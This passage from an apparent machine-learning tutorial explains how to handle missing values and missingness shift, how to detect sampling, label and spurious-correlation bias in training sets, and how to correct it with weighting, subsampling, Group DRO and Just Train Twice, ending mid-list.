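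The developer can also hide some of the recorded values during training, so that the model practises on more gaps than the data contain. Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, train a neural network on each record $x$ and on a copy $x'$ with a further 20% of its fields hidden at random, using the loss

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda_1\,\ell(f(x'),y)+\lambda_2\,\ell(f(x'),\hat y(x))$$

The last term pushes the prediction for the masked copy towards $\hat y(x)$, the network's prediction for the unmasked record. It applies only when the confidence of $\hat y(x)$ is at least 95%.

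### What better imputation buys

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for Prediction*, measured how much prediction improves when imputation is more accurate. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 numerical data sets completely at random, which is the easiest case for imputation. They filled the gaps with column means, chained linear regressions, chained random forests (missForest), or conditional means from a fitted multivariate normal distribution. They then trained XGBoost, a plain neural network and SAINT (a transformer for tables) on each completed table, with and without missingness indicators, and repeated everything on ten random splits.

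For each data set and predictor, they then regressed prediction accuracy on imputation accuracy, both measured by $R^2$ (the share of variance explained). The slopes were mostly positive but rarely above 0.1, and for XGBoost they averaged about 0.025 or less. With half the values missing, the best imputer beat column means by about 0.3 in imputation $R^2$. For XGBoost, that corresponds to a gain of only $0.3\times0.025=0.0075$ in prediction $R^2$. The plain neural network benefited more from better imputation. Indicators generally reduced the benefit, except for XGBoost with half the values missing, which gained from better imputation, especially missForest, when it had indicators. Without them, no imputer beat XGBoost's native handling of missing values.

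The indicators improved predictions even though the values were missing completely at random, so the fact that a value was missing carried no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that an indicator works as a switch, letting the model's prediction jump at filled-in values as in the example above. They tested this by shuffling each record's indicators among the columns, which kept the number of values marked missing but not which ones. The shuffled indicators made the neural networks worse and left XGBoost unchanged. The benefit therefore depends on knowing which fields are missing, which is consistent with the proposed explanation but doesn't prove it.

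When they repeated the experiment with an MNAR mechanism that hid higher values more often, better imputation helped even less. For XGBoost and SAINT without indicators, it made predictions slightly worse on average, probably because a repeated mean is easier to recognise as a missing value than a plausible estimate is. Adding indicators should therefore come before spending time on a better imputer. But no combination was best on all 19 data sets, and missForest with XGBoost and indicators came first on only 4.

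### When the gaps change

A missingness shift is a change, between training and use, in which values are missing or why. Suppose a hospital tests half its patients for lactate, and 16% of the tested patients get worse, compared with 4% of the untested ones. If it has no other measurements to use, a model trained on these patients predicts a 4% risk for anyone without a lactate value. If the laboratory then closes for a week and nobody is tested, the model predicts 4% for every patient, but the true rate is 10%.

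Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, describe the choice as one between two targets:

$$P(Y\mid X_{\text{obs}},M)\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(Y\mid X_{\text{obs}})$$

The first uses the pattern and is at least as accurate as long as the missingness stays the same. The second ignores it, would give the correct 10% during the closure, and doesn't change under a missingness shift. Leaving out the indicators isn't enough to get the second, since a flexible model can read the pattern off the filled-in values. The developer has to average the prediction over the plausible values of the missing fields:

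$$P(Y\mid x_{\text{obs}})=\int P(Y\mid x_{\text{obs}},x_{\text{mis}})\,P(x_{\text{mis}}\mid x_{\text{obs}})\,dx_{\text{mis}}$$

Multiple imputation without indicators approximates this integral, but it generally needs data that are MAR or close to it. Estimating the risk of all patients with a lactate of 3, tested or not, requires knowing how the untested ones fared, and nobody knows which untested patients had a lactate of 3. The target that is robust to shift is therefore the harder one to estimate.

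Catoire and colleagues confirmed in simulations that methods using the pattern of missing values come close to the best possible error under MNAR as well as MAR, but they didn't simulate a shift. Their real-data example is less convincing. They predicted severe injury in 678 accident patients in Bordeaux, 147 of whom had it. They scored the forecasts by the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better). Pattern sub-models scored 0.165 and multiple imputation 0.228. Forecasting the overall rate of 21.7% for every patient would score about 0.170, so multiple imputation did worse than using no patient data at all, and the sub-models did only slightly better. Adding indicators to the multiple imputation gave 0.299. Something other than the choice of target must have gone wrong in those models.

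A model trained only on complete data can fail badly when its inputs have missing values. Lee and colleagues tested this on ten data sets with values missing at random (MAR). The figures are AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance.

| Model and training data | Tested on complete data | Tested with 30% missing |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, complete data | 91.2 | 75.3 |
| XGBoost, 30% missing | 89.7 | 86.2 |
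| MIRRAMS, complete data with masking | 91.9 | 87.6 |

XGBoost can't learn where to send records with missing values if its training data has no gaps. Training it on incomplete data lowered its score by 1.5 points on complete records and raised it by nearly 11 on incomplete ones. Lee and colleagues didn't try training XGBoost on artificially masked copies of the complete data, which would be the obvious simple alternative to their method. Most of the advantage in the table may come from masking itself, not from their loss function.

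Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, ran a broader test on 36 classification data sets. Their method starts from the ordinary imputation that gives the best validation accuracy, then trains the classifier together with a network that adjusts the filled-in values to improve the classification. It also hides some recorded values during training. In each case, they compared the method with whichever of five ordinary imputers had the highest test accuracy.

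| Missing rate in training → test | Mean difference in accuracy (points) | Cases won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.3 | −1.5 | 25% |
| 0.3 → 0.1 | −1.5 | 26% |
| 0.1 → 0.5 | +12.4 | 74% |
| 0.1 → 0.7 | +8.7 | 67% |
| 0.3 → 0.5 | +14.3 | 82% |
| 0.3 → 0.7 | +10.6 | 82% |

The percentages are shares of all combinations of data set and missingness setting, not of the 36 data sets. Salvador and colleagues attribute the pattern to the size of the shift. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the shifts from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 0.5 are equal but had opposite results. In all four winning rows, at least half the test values were missing.

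When the missingness mechanism changed between training and test data but the missingness rate did not, the method won in about 80% of cases where the test data were MNAR or the mechanism changed from MNAR to MCAR. It won in only about 24% of cases where the test data were MAR or the mechanism changed from MAR to MCAR. On a larger set of 98 data sets with no shift, it performed about the same as column means.

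These results show that ordinary imputation can fail under a large shift, but they are weak evidence that adjusting imputations to the task helps. All the methods fed the same small neural network, and the comparison included no indicators or tree models. Salvador and colleagues also did not test the method without its random masking, so masking alone might explain the gains.

Indicators did well in the only one of these studies that tested them directly under a shift, though they ought to be vulnerable to one. In *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked records such as connected sensors. Half the values in the training data were missing, high ones more often, and the test data had values missing at random. Most of the models they plotted did worse with 25% missing at random than with 50%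 missing in the same pattern as in training, so a shift can hurt even when it leaves fewer gaps. A plain network that filled gaps with zeros and added indicators remained competitive with the specialised methods. The test covered only four data sets of at most 2,000 records, and only shifts towards random or no missingness. A shift that reverses the meaning of a gap, as in the laboratory example, could be much worse for indicators.

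### Avoiding fields that are often missing

Some models can get by without the missing values. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, define a model's missingness reliance $\rho(h)$ as the share of records for which it needs at least one missing value, and train the model $h$ to minimise

$$\mathbb E[L(Y,h(X))]+\alpha\,\rho(h)$$

A larger $\alpha$ reduces reliance on missing values but may also reduce accuracy. In one example, an ordinary decision tree for cognitive impairment starts with a measurement from a brain scan that 77% of patients never had. The tree trained to avoid missing values starts with a cheap cognitive test and uses the scan only if the score is low. Its AUROC is 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree, and it never needs a missing value because doctors order scans for just the patients with low scores.

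On data from patients with suspected dementia, this training cut a random forest's reliance from 66% to 3%, while its AUROC rose from 75% to 78%. A linear model for credit risk also became less reliant, from 75% to 6%, but its AUROC fell from 79.1% to 75.8%. Linear models can adapt less because they use the same fields for every record.

The approach works when other fields predict which values will be missing. If a field is missing completely at random in 30% of records and the model uses it for everyone, reliance on missing values can't be below 30%. A change in which values are missing can also undo the benefit. For example, if the hospital starts rationing scans, the tree will again need scans that don't exist. Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge this risk but haven't tested it.

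### Choosing a method

1. Find out which fields can be missing in use, and who or what decides. If every record will be complete for the same reasons as the complete training records were, training on those alone is valid under any mechanism, given enough of them.
2. Train two cheap baselines: boosted trees with native handling, and a model on column means with indicators. Compute the means from the training set only, and use the same stored values for the test set and in deployment.
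3. Try a better imputer, keeping the indicators, and adopt it only if it improves predictions on held-out records.
4. If the reasons for the gaps should stay the same, let the model use the pattern. If they may change, mask extra values in training. If the change could reverse what a gap means, and MAR is plausible, average over the missing values without indicators.
5. If people have to supply the inputs by hand or understand the answer, try a model that avoids fields they often lack.
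6. Run the stress test below on every candidate, then track the missing rate of each field after deployment.

The stress test hides 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the recorded values in held-out records, using the mechanisms below. It should also include incomplete records, because complete ones may be unusual cases. The first five mechanisms follow Ferrini and colleagues, and the last follows Lee and colleagues.

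| Which values to hide | What it imitates |
|---|---|
| Any value, with equal probability | Lapses in data entry |
| All the fields of randomly chosen records | A sensor that goes offline |
| Values in the columns most informative about the outcome | Loss of a key test |
| High values more often than low ones | Heavier people withholding their weight |
| Values that point to the record's true class | Smokers with heart disease not admitting that they smoke |
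| Values in some columns, with a probability that depends on the others | Doctors ordering tests by age or symptoms |

Testing each model on the missingness mechanism and rate it was trained on, as well as on others, separates the effect of the shift from the effect of having less information. The data also need to contain enough information that removing values can hurt predictions. Ferrini and colleagues found that on three standard benchmarks, where 90% to 99% of the entries are zeros, every method looked robust until 85% to 90% of the values were missing.

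Salvador and colleagues measure robustness by the recovery ratio, which is accuracy with missing values divided by accuracy on the complete data. When the missing rate changed, their method averaged 0.82 and the ordinary imputers about 0.70. The ratio can be high even when a model is useless. If 80% of records belong to one class and a model is 90% accurate on complete data, it will still have a recovery ratio of 0.89 if it always predicts the larger class when values are missing. Reports should therefore include the accuracy of always predicting the larger class beside each result. At missing rates where a model does no better than this, the system should request more data or pass the record to a person.

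## Detecting bias in a training set

Bias is harder to detect than missing values. A program can count the blanks that missing values leave, but a biased data set can be complete, and every example in it can look normal. Bias arises in four main ways, and each needs its own check.

| Kind of bias | How it arises | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative sampling | Collection or filtering favours some kinds of case | Compare the data with a reference population | Differences in anything the reference doesn't record |
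| Labels that encode past decisions or annotators' habits | Old rulings serve as right answers, or annotators all take the same shortcuts | Train on part of the input; compare labels with independent evidence | Patterns that need the full input; biases that the other evidence shares |
| Random label errors | Slips and misclicks | Confident learning; examples that stay hard during training | Errors that the model has learned to repeat |
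| Spurious correlations | A feature happens to go with the label where the data came from | Error rates by group; attribution maps | Features that nobody thought to make into a group or can't recognise on a map |

A data set can have all four at once. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits the standard benchmark for sorting documents, a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. All the pages come from litigation against American tobacco companies.

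### Comparing the data with a reference population

To check the sampling, the analyst needs figures for the population on which the model will be used, such as a hospital's full admissions list or a random sample of real inputs. For each attribute that both sources record, the analyst divides each group's share of the data set by its share of the population. If 5% of the training patients but 20% of the admitted patients are over 80, the ratio is 0.25. When there are many attributes, the analyst can save time by training a classifier to tell the data set's records from records of the population. If the classifier beats chance on records held out from its training, the two sources differ, and the features it relies on show where.

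A check for bias can miss it in attributes the check doesn't cover. RVL-CDIP has about 25,000 pages in each category, but no page is later than 2006 and nearly all are scans of paper. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 documents in the same categories from other sources, mostly newer and created on computers. Models that use only the page image lost up to 28 points of accuracy on these documents, while models that read the text lost 3 to 4.

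For a language model, the sample also depends on the filters that developers use to remove toxic or low-quality web pages. An auditor can run a filter on text by or about different groups and compare how much it removes. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters this way on web pages and on a controlled set of dialogues, lyrics and social media posts. It also found that African American Language was often underrepresented in open pretraining corpora. Filters trained to treat Wikipedia and similar pages as high quality tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

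Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One filter, a list of sexual words that developers used to build the well-known pretraining corpus C4, flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mention women and 47.3% of those that mention men. It flagged 99.3% of Central American mentions, while two trained classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the same passages, so vocabulary is a likelier cause of the list's flags than hostile content.

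These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They don't show what share of each group's sentences a developer would lose, and a group can have a high rate on one filter partly because the other three seldom flag its sentences. Two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This is evidence that the filters remove a lot of harmless text, but it isn't an error rate for a whole corpus, because the sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the filters disagreed.

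### Error rates by group

The usual check for a spurious correlation is to train a model and compare its accuracy across groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that a conventionally trained network on Waterbirds recognised 99.7% of landbirds on land and 93.6% of waterbirds on water, but only 77.8% of landbirds on water and 57.3% of waterbirds on land. Accuracy fell for both kinds of bird against the unusual background, so the likely cause is the background rather than waterbirds being harder to recognise.

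The comparison has to use held-out examples to rule out memorisation, and each group needs enough of them to estimate accuracy precisely. If a model gets 30 of 40 examples right in a group, its true accuracy there could be from about 60% to 86%.

Measuring accuracy by group also requires someone to choose the groups. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, point out that the attribute people annotate may not be the shortcut the model uses, and that the shortcut can change with the model's architecture or even its random starting values. The method also relies on the labels being correct. If a company's past managers undervalued women's applications, a model that copies their decisions will score equally well on women and men.

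### Training on part of the input

Annotators' habits can make a label predictable from information that shouldn't be enough to predict it. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large data set for this task, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of these three labels. The label shouldn't be predictable from the hypothesis alone.

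Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that never saw the premises. It labelled 67.0% of examples correctly, while always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. The classifier could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had taken shortcuts. They often wrote a contradiction by adding a word like "nobody", and a sentence that follows from the premise by replacing a specific word like "dog" with a general one like "animal". The example in their instructions contained "animals" and "outdoors", and both words became clues to the label. One of the best models of the time that did see the premises scored 93.4% on the examples this classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

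Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the test in general form:

1. Choose a part of the input that shouldn't determine the label.
2. Remove everything else from both the training and the test examples.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what is left.
4. Test it, and compare the result with always guessing the commonest label.

The same test works on other kinds of data. Lawyers stamped an identification code on about 92% of the pages in RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach trained a classifier only on features of these codes, such as their position and digits, and it chose the right category for 69.2% of pages, compared with about 6% by chance. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar telltale patterns in hypotheses written by language models instead of crowdworkers, and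 classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on another model's than on people's. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes finding the affected examples in a visual test set by cross-validation. A classifier trained on most of the questions, without their images, predicts the answers to the rest, which gives each question a bias score.

A high score shows that a shortcut exists, but showing that a model uses it requires a further experiment. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied benchmarks in which a language model has to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. In one set of 311 runs, the procedure for planting errors had left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so the faulty step was the last one with any reasoning in all but one run. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible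 reasoning to the later steps, those models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, fell by at most 9. Larson and Leach made the corresponding check by erasing the codes, and a leading document model's score fell by 11 points.

A low score from a hypothesis-only model is much weaker evidence than a high one, because a bias may show up only when a model reads both sentences. Feng and colleagues hid half of a code in each premise and half in each hypothesis, so a model could predict every label from the two sentences together but not from either one alone. Similarly, in real data from SNLI, adding only the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only model raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although a person would learn almost nothing from that noun.

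### Confident learning

Random label errors follow no pattern that a model can learn, so the predictions of a model trained on mostly correct labels will tend to differ from the wrong ones. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses these differences to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. The method starts from each example's predicted class probabilities. These must come from a model that didn't train on that example, which cross-validation ensures, because a model that has memorised a wrong label will predict it.

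The obvious rule is to suspect any label that isn't the model's top choice. But models are often more confident about some classes than others, so confident learning sets a separate threshold for each class $j$. The threshold is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ over the set $X_j$ of examples with that label:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j;x)$$

An example counts as a likely member of class $j$ if its probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. If it passes several thresholds, it goes to the class with the highest probability, and if it passes none, it isn't counted.

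Suppose each photograph in a training set is labelled dog or fox, and the thresholds for the model's predicted probabilities are 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for fox. A photograph labelled fox with a dog probability of 0.85 counts as a likely dog. One with a dog probability of 0.7 counts as neither, even though dog is the model's top choice.

| Given label | Photographs | Counted as dog | Counted as fox | Estimated dogs | Estimated foxes |
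|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 120 | 72 | 8 | 108 | 12 |
| Fox | 80 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |

The two "counted" columns form the count matrix, which leaves out 80 uncertain photographs. To account for them, the method scales each row up to its full size. In the fox row, 10 of the 40 counted photographs look like dogs, so the method estimates that 20 of all 80 photographs in the row are dogs. The total estimate is $12+20=32$ wrong labels, or 16%. The analyst can inspect the 18 photographs counted against their labels, or rank the photographs in each row by how far the other class's probability exceeds the given class's, then take the top 20 from the fox row and the top 12 from the other row.

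Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the counts identify all the wrong labels and no correct ones. The main condition is that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, not on the individual photograph. Foxes can be mislabelled more often than dogs, for example, but a blurred photograph of a fox must be no more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. Each label must also be more likely to be given to a photograph of its own class than to one of any other class, and the model's probabilities must not be too far off.

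### Audits of well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten popular data sets. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of the flagged examples in the two largest data sets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with its label. The measured error rate averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for the sketches of QuickDraw. The rate for ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, was 5.8%. These rates are lower bounds, because nobody checked the examples that the method hadn't flagged.

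The workers confirmed that only 51% of the flagged examples were mislabelled on average, ranging from 15% on MNIST to 90% on AudioSet's sound clips. Deleting everything flagged would have removed many good examples. Correcting the labels didn't change how models ranked on the two benchmarks examined, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But larger networks reproduced more of the wrong labels, and a modest increase in the share of mislabelled images would have made a smaller network the better choice.

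Label errors matter more as models improve. Developers often build a hard test set by keeping the examples that models get wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows that this collects label errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 images have wrong labels, and a model classifies 95% of the others correctly. It misclassifies about 49 correctly labelled images, and it is also marked wrong on the 30 mislabelled ones because it gives the true answer. The new test set therefore has about 79 images, and 38% of them have wrong labels.

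Auditing only suspicious cases is an efficient way to find errors, but it doesn't measure the error rate of the whole dataset. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected a benchmark of questions about long documents by reviewing those that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that the error rate of the whole benchmark remains unmeasured.

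Seven student volunteers inspected all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every label they doubted. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The error rate was 31% for letters and 1.5% for résumés. The best published model scores 98.8% on this benchmark, which is possible only if it reproduces most of the wrong labels.

### Examples that stay hard during training

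Another group of methods watches the model while it trains. A network usually learns patterns shared by many examples first and memorises the exceptions later. One measure, the area under the margin, averages over the $T$ passes through the training data how far the model's score $z$ for the given label $y$ exceeds its highest score for any other:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[z^{(t)}_{y}(x)-\max_{k\neq y}z^{(t)}_{k}(x)\Big]$$

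A low or negative value means that training on the rest of the data kept pushing the model towards a different answer. The label may be wrong, the example may contradict a spurious correlation, or the example may be difficult. The value alone doesn't show which of these is the cause, and Li and colleagues make the same objection to methods based on errors, losses or gradients.

Kumar's method looks for the exceptions after training instead. It blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes, on the theory that memorised answers are more fragile than answers based on a shared rule. The only evidence is a single run on Waterbirds, where it flagged about 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds and between 3.5% and 7.3% of the others. Because the others are far more numerous, only 169 of the 462 flagged images (36.6%) were birds on unusual backgrounds.

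How much these false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with the flagged images. Kumar trained a new model on images drawn equally often from the flagged and unflagged images of each class. Given the flag rates above, this raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to about 13% of the images drawn. Some ordinary waterbirds are also drawn more often, but they do little harm because their labels are correct. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

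If the developer had mistaken the same 462 images for label errors and deleted them, the training set would have lost about 39 of its 56 waterbirds on land, and the background would have predicted the label even better. Deletion can also create new patterns. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, so it would become a clue to those classes. Upweighting is risky when many of the suspect examples really are mislabelled, because it gives the wrong labels more influence on the model. It is therefore worth having people inspect a random sample of the suspect examples before deleting or upweighting them.

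### Tracing what the model relied on

When nobody can guess the spurious feature in advance, attribution maps may reveal it. A map gives each pixel of an image a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Looking at thousands of maps one by one is impractical, so Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in 2019 to group them:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image that the model assigns to one class.
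2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to those most similar to it, and use spectral clustering to divide the resulting network into groups with few links between them.
4. Look for gaps in the eigenvalues of the network's matrix, which indicate how many distinct groups there are.
5. Inspect images from each group to see what the model was using.

In the best-known case, SpRAy found a group of horse photographs with high scores in a corner of the image, where a photo archive had printed its name. SpRAy works well for a shortcut like this, which is in roughly the same place each time and in only some of the images. It can miss a colour cast over the whole picture, which leaves no distinctive spot on the map. It can also miss a shortcut in every image of the class, which may produce a single group that looks like the model's normal way of working.

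Data attribution goes back from a prediction to the training examples behind it. The effect of example $i$ on a test case $z$ is the change in the loss on $z$ if the developer retrained without $i$. Retraining once per example is too expensive for most models, so influence functions estimate the change from gradients:

$$\ell(\theta_{-i};z)-\ell(\theta;z)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla\ell(\theta;z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta;z_i)$$

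Here $z_i$ is the training example, $\theta_{-i}$ the parameters after training without it, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative value means that the example made this prediction worse. If a model classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the most harmful examples may be landbirds against similar wooded backgrounds, which suggests that the background caused the error.

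The formula assumes that training reached a well-behaved minimum, which is doubtful for large networks, so its estimates for them can be unreliable. It also needs a known mistake to start from, and it underestimates the effect of faults that many examples share. If 500 pages have the same wrong label for the same reason, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

### Labels that are wrong in the same way throughout

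These methods can miss most of the bad labels when errors aren't random, as confident learning did on RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach ran it on the data set's 40,000 test pages with eleven different models. Their review had found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated between 2% and 6%, depending on the model, and the pages it flagged included between 10.5% and 22.8% of the bad labels. The most accurate model found the fewest because it had best learned the data set's conventions, including mistaken ones such as filing certain memos as letters.

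The clearest case is a placeholder page that reads "image not available", which usually has the label "advertisement" in the data set. The test set has 54 of these pages, and 43 have that label. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54. Comparing labels with predictions would therefore flag only the 11 pages with other labels and miss the 43 labeled "advertisement", though none of the 54 belongs in any category.

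No statistic computed from the training set alone can detect biased labels in general. A data set in which some memos are labeled "letter" by mistake can be identical to one in which "letter" properly includes those memos, so any calculation gives the same result on both. Similarly, recorded values can't distinguish data missing at random (MAR) from data missing not at random (MNAR).

Evidence of bias in a training set has to come from outside it. RVL-CDIP has no published definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write criteria before they could judge whether a label was wrong. The 10.5% figure depends on those criteria, and they admit that the line between letters and memos is often unclear. Where possible, reviewers should judge examples without seeing the existing labels, and at least some reviewers should come from outside the group that made those labels.

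Such a review doesn't have to cover every example. If reviewers find 42 errors in a random sample of 400, the error rate is 10.5%, give or take 3 points. A sample of 16,000 RVL-CDIP training pages gave an estimated error rate of 8.1%, and a later full review found 9.0%. Both figures exclude pages that fit two categories. However, the full review revealed patterns that the sample had missed, such as press releases filed under two different categories.

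If the labels are past decisions, asking more people to judge the same cases may only reproduce the old bias. Comparing the decisions with what happened afterwards is a better check. A bank can see whether the applicants it approved repaid their loans, but it has no such record for those it turned down. To find out whether it was wrong to reject them, it would have to lend to a random sample of such applicants.

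## Correcting biased training data

When a data set under-represents a group, the simplest correction is to give that group's examples more weight. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are over 65, but only 200 of the 1,000 records in its training set are theirs. An importance weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so each older patient counts $0.5/0.2=2.5$ times and each younger one $0.5/0.8=0.625$ times. The developer multiplies every example's loss by its weight:

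$$\hat R_w(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

The same weights correct a test result. A model that is correct for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones is 90% accurate on the sample but would be only 82.5% accurate on the population.

Weighting makes estimates noisier, because 200 records now determine half the result. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an average of the same precision:

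$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{800\times0.625^2+200\times2.5^2}=640$$

Weighting also works only if the older patients in the sample resemble older patients in general. If all 200 came from intensive care, weighting would magnify that bias. If the sample has no older patients, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

### Why weights can have no effect

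Waterbirds, the set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, has these training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that looks only at the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95%, and gets all 240 of the others wrong. If the developer gives the four groups equal total weight, each waterbird on land counts 21.4 times and each landbird on land 0.34 times. The background rule then scores 50%, no better than guessing, so the weighted loss favours the bird's shape. (The effective sample size falls to about 650.)

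The trouble is that a large network can memorise the 240 exceptions. Once its loss on every image is close to zero, multiplying those losses by weights changes almost nothing. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, explain this for linear classifiers whose training data a straight boundary can separate. With enough training, logistic regression settles on the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine that margin, whatever their weights. (Their table of Waterbirds counts has the right numbers but swaps the labels, so that the 56 appear as landbirds on water.)

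Weighting therefore needs regularisation, which here means anything that stops the model from fitting its training data perfectly. The usual forms are a penalty on large parameters and early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data.

### Balancing by throwing data away

Subsampling keeps an equal number of examples from every group. On Waterbirds, that means keeping 56 images from each group, or 224 in all, and discarding more than 95% of the data. Subsampling helps even though more data normally makes a classifier better.

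*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains the effect using extreme values. In a simple example, two classes differ in one measurement, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and the boundary is midway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the higher class. The more examples a class has, the further its most extreme one lies from the class mean. This distance is typically about 3.7 standard deviations with 10,000 examples and about 2.3 with 100. If the lower class has 10,000 examples and the higher class 100, the boundary moves about $(3.7-2.3)/2=0.7$ standard deviations towards the smaller class and misclassifies more of its members. Keeping only 100 examples of each class moves the boundary back near the middle.

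Collecting more of the larger class makes the problem worse. With a million examples, its most extreme point is about 4.75 standard deviations from the mean, and the boundary moves by 1.2 standard deviations. The effect disappears when the measurement has a hard limit, as in a uniform distribution, because both classes then reach their limits. The theory covers only linear classifiers on separable data, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, also support it.

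Subsampling depends less on regularisation than weighting does, because it removes some of the examples that keep the decision boundary in the wrong place, but it loses the information in the discarded images.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) keeps all the data and adjusts the weights during training. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

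$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\hat R_g(\theta)$$

Training only on the current worst group would make the model swing from one group to another. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one, and alternate two updates:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q\hat R_g(\theta)}}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\,e^{\eta_q\hat R_{g'}(\theta)}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla\hat R_g(\theta)$$

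The first raises the weights of groups with high losses, and the second is an ordinary training step with those weights. Suppose three of four groups have a loss of 0.1, the fourth has a loss of 1.5, and the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same for 20 updates, the fourth group's weight would grow from 25% to about 85%. As the model improves on that group, the group's weight grows more slowly.

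Group DRO also fails on a network that has memorised its training data, because the training loss is then near zero even for the worst group. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues found that it scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, the same as ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large parameters raised this to 86.7%, while ordinary training with the same penalty scored 37.8%. On Waterbirds, with a strong penalty, group DRO scored 84.6% and ordinary training 21.3%. Regularisation lowers ordinary training's worst-group accuracy here because a model that can't fit all the data fits the small groups worst.

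Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The groups don't have to be exactly right. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the sex label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was still 78.9%.

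### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training example by group is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids it by using a first model's mistakes as a stand-in for the small groups:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes, with regularisation, so that it learns the easy pattern but doesn't memorise the exceptions.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Repeat each of those examples $\lambda$ times in the training set.
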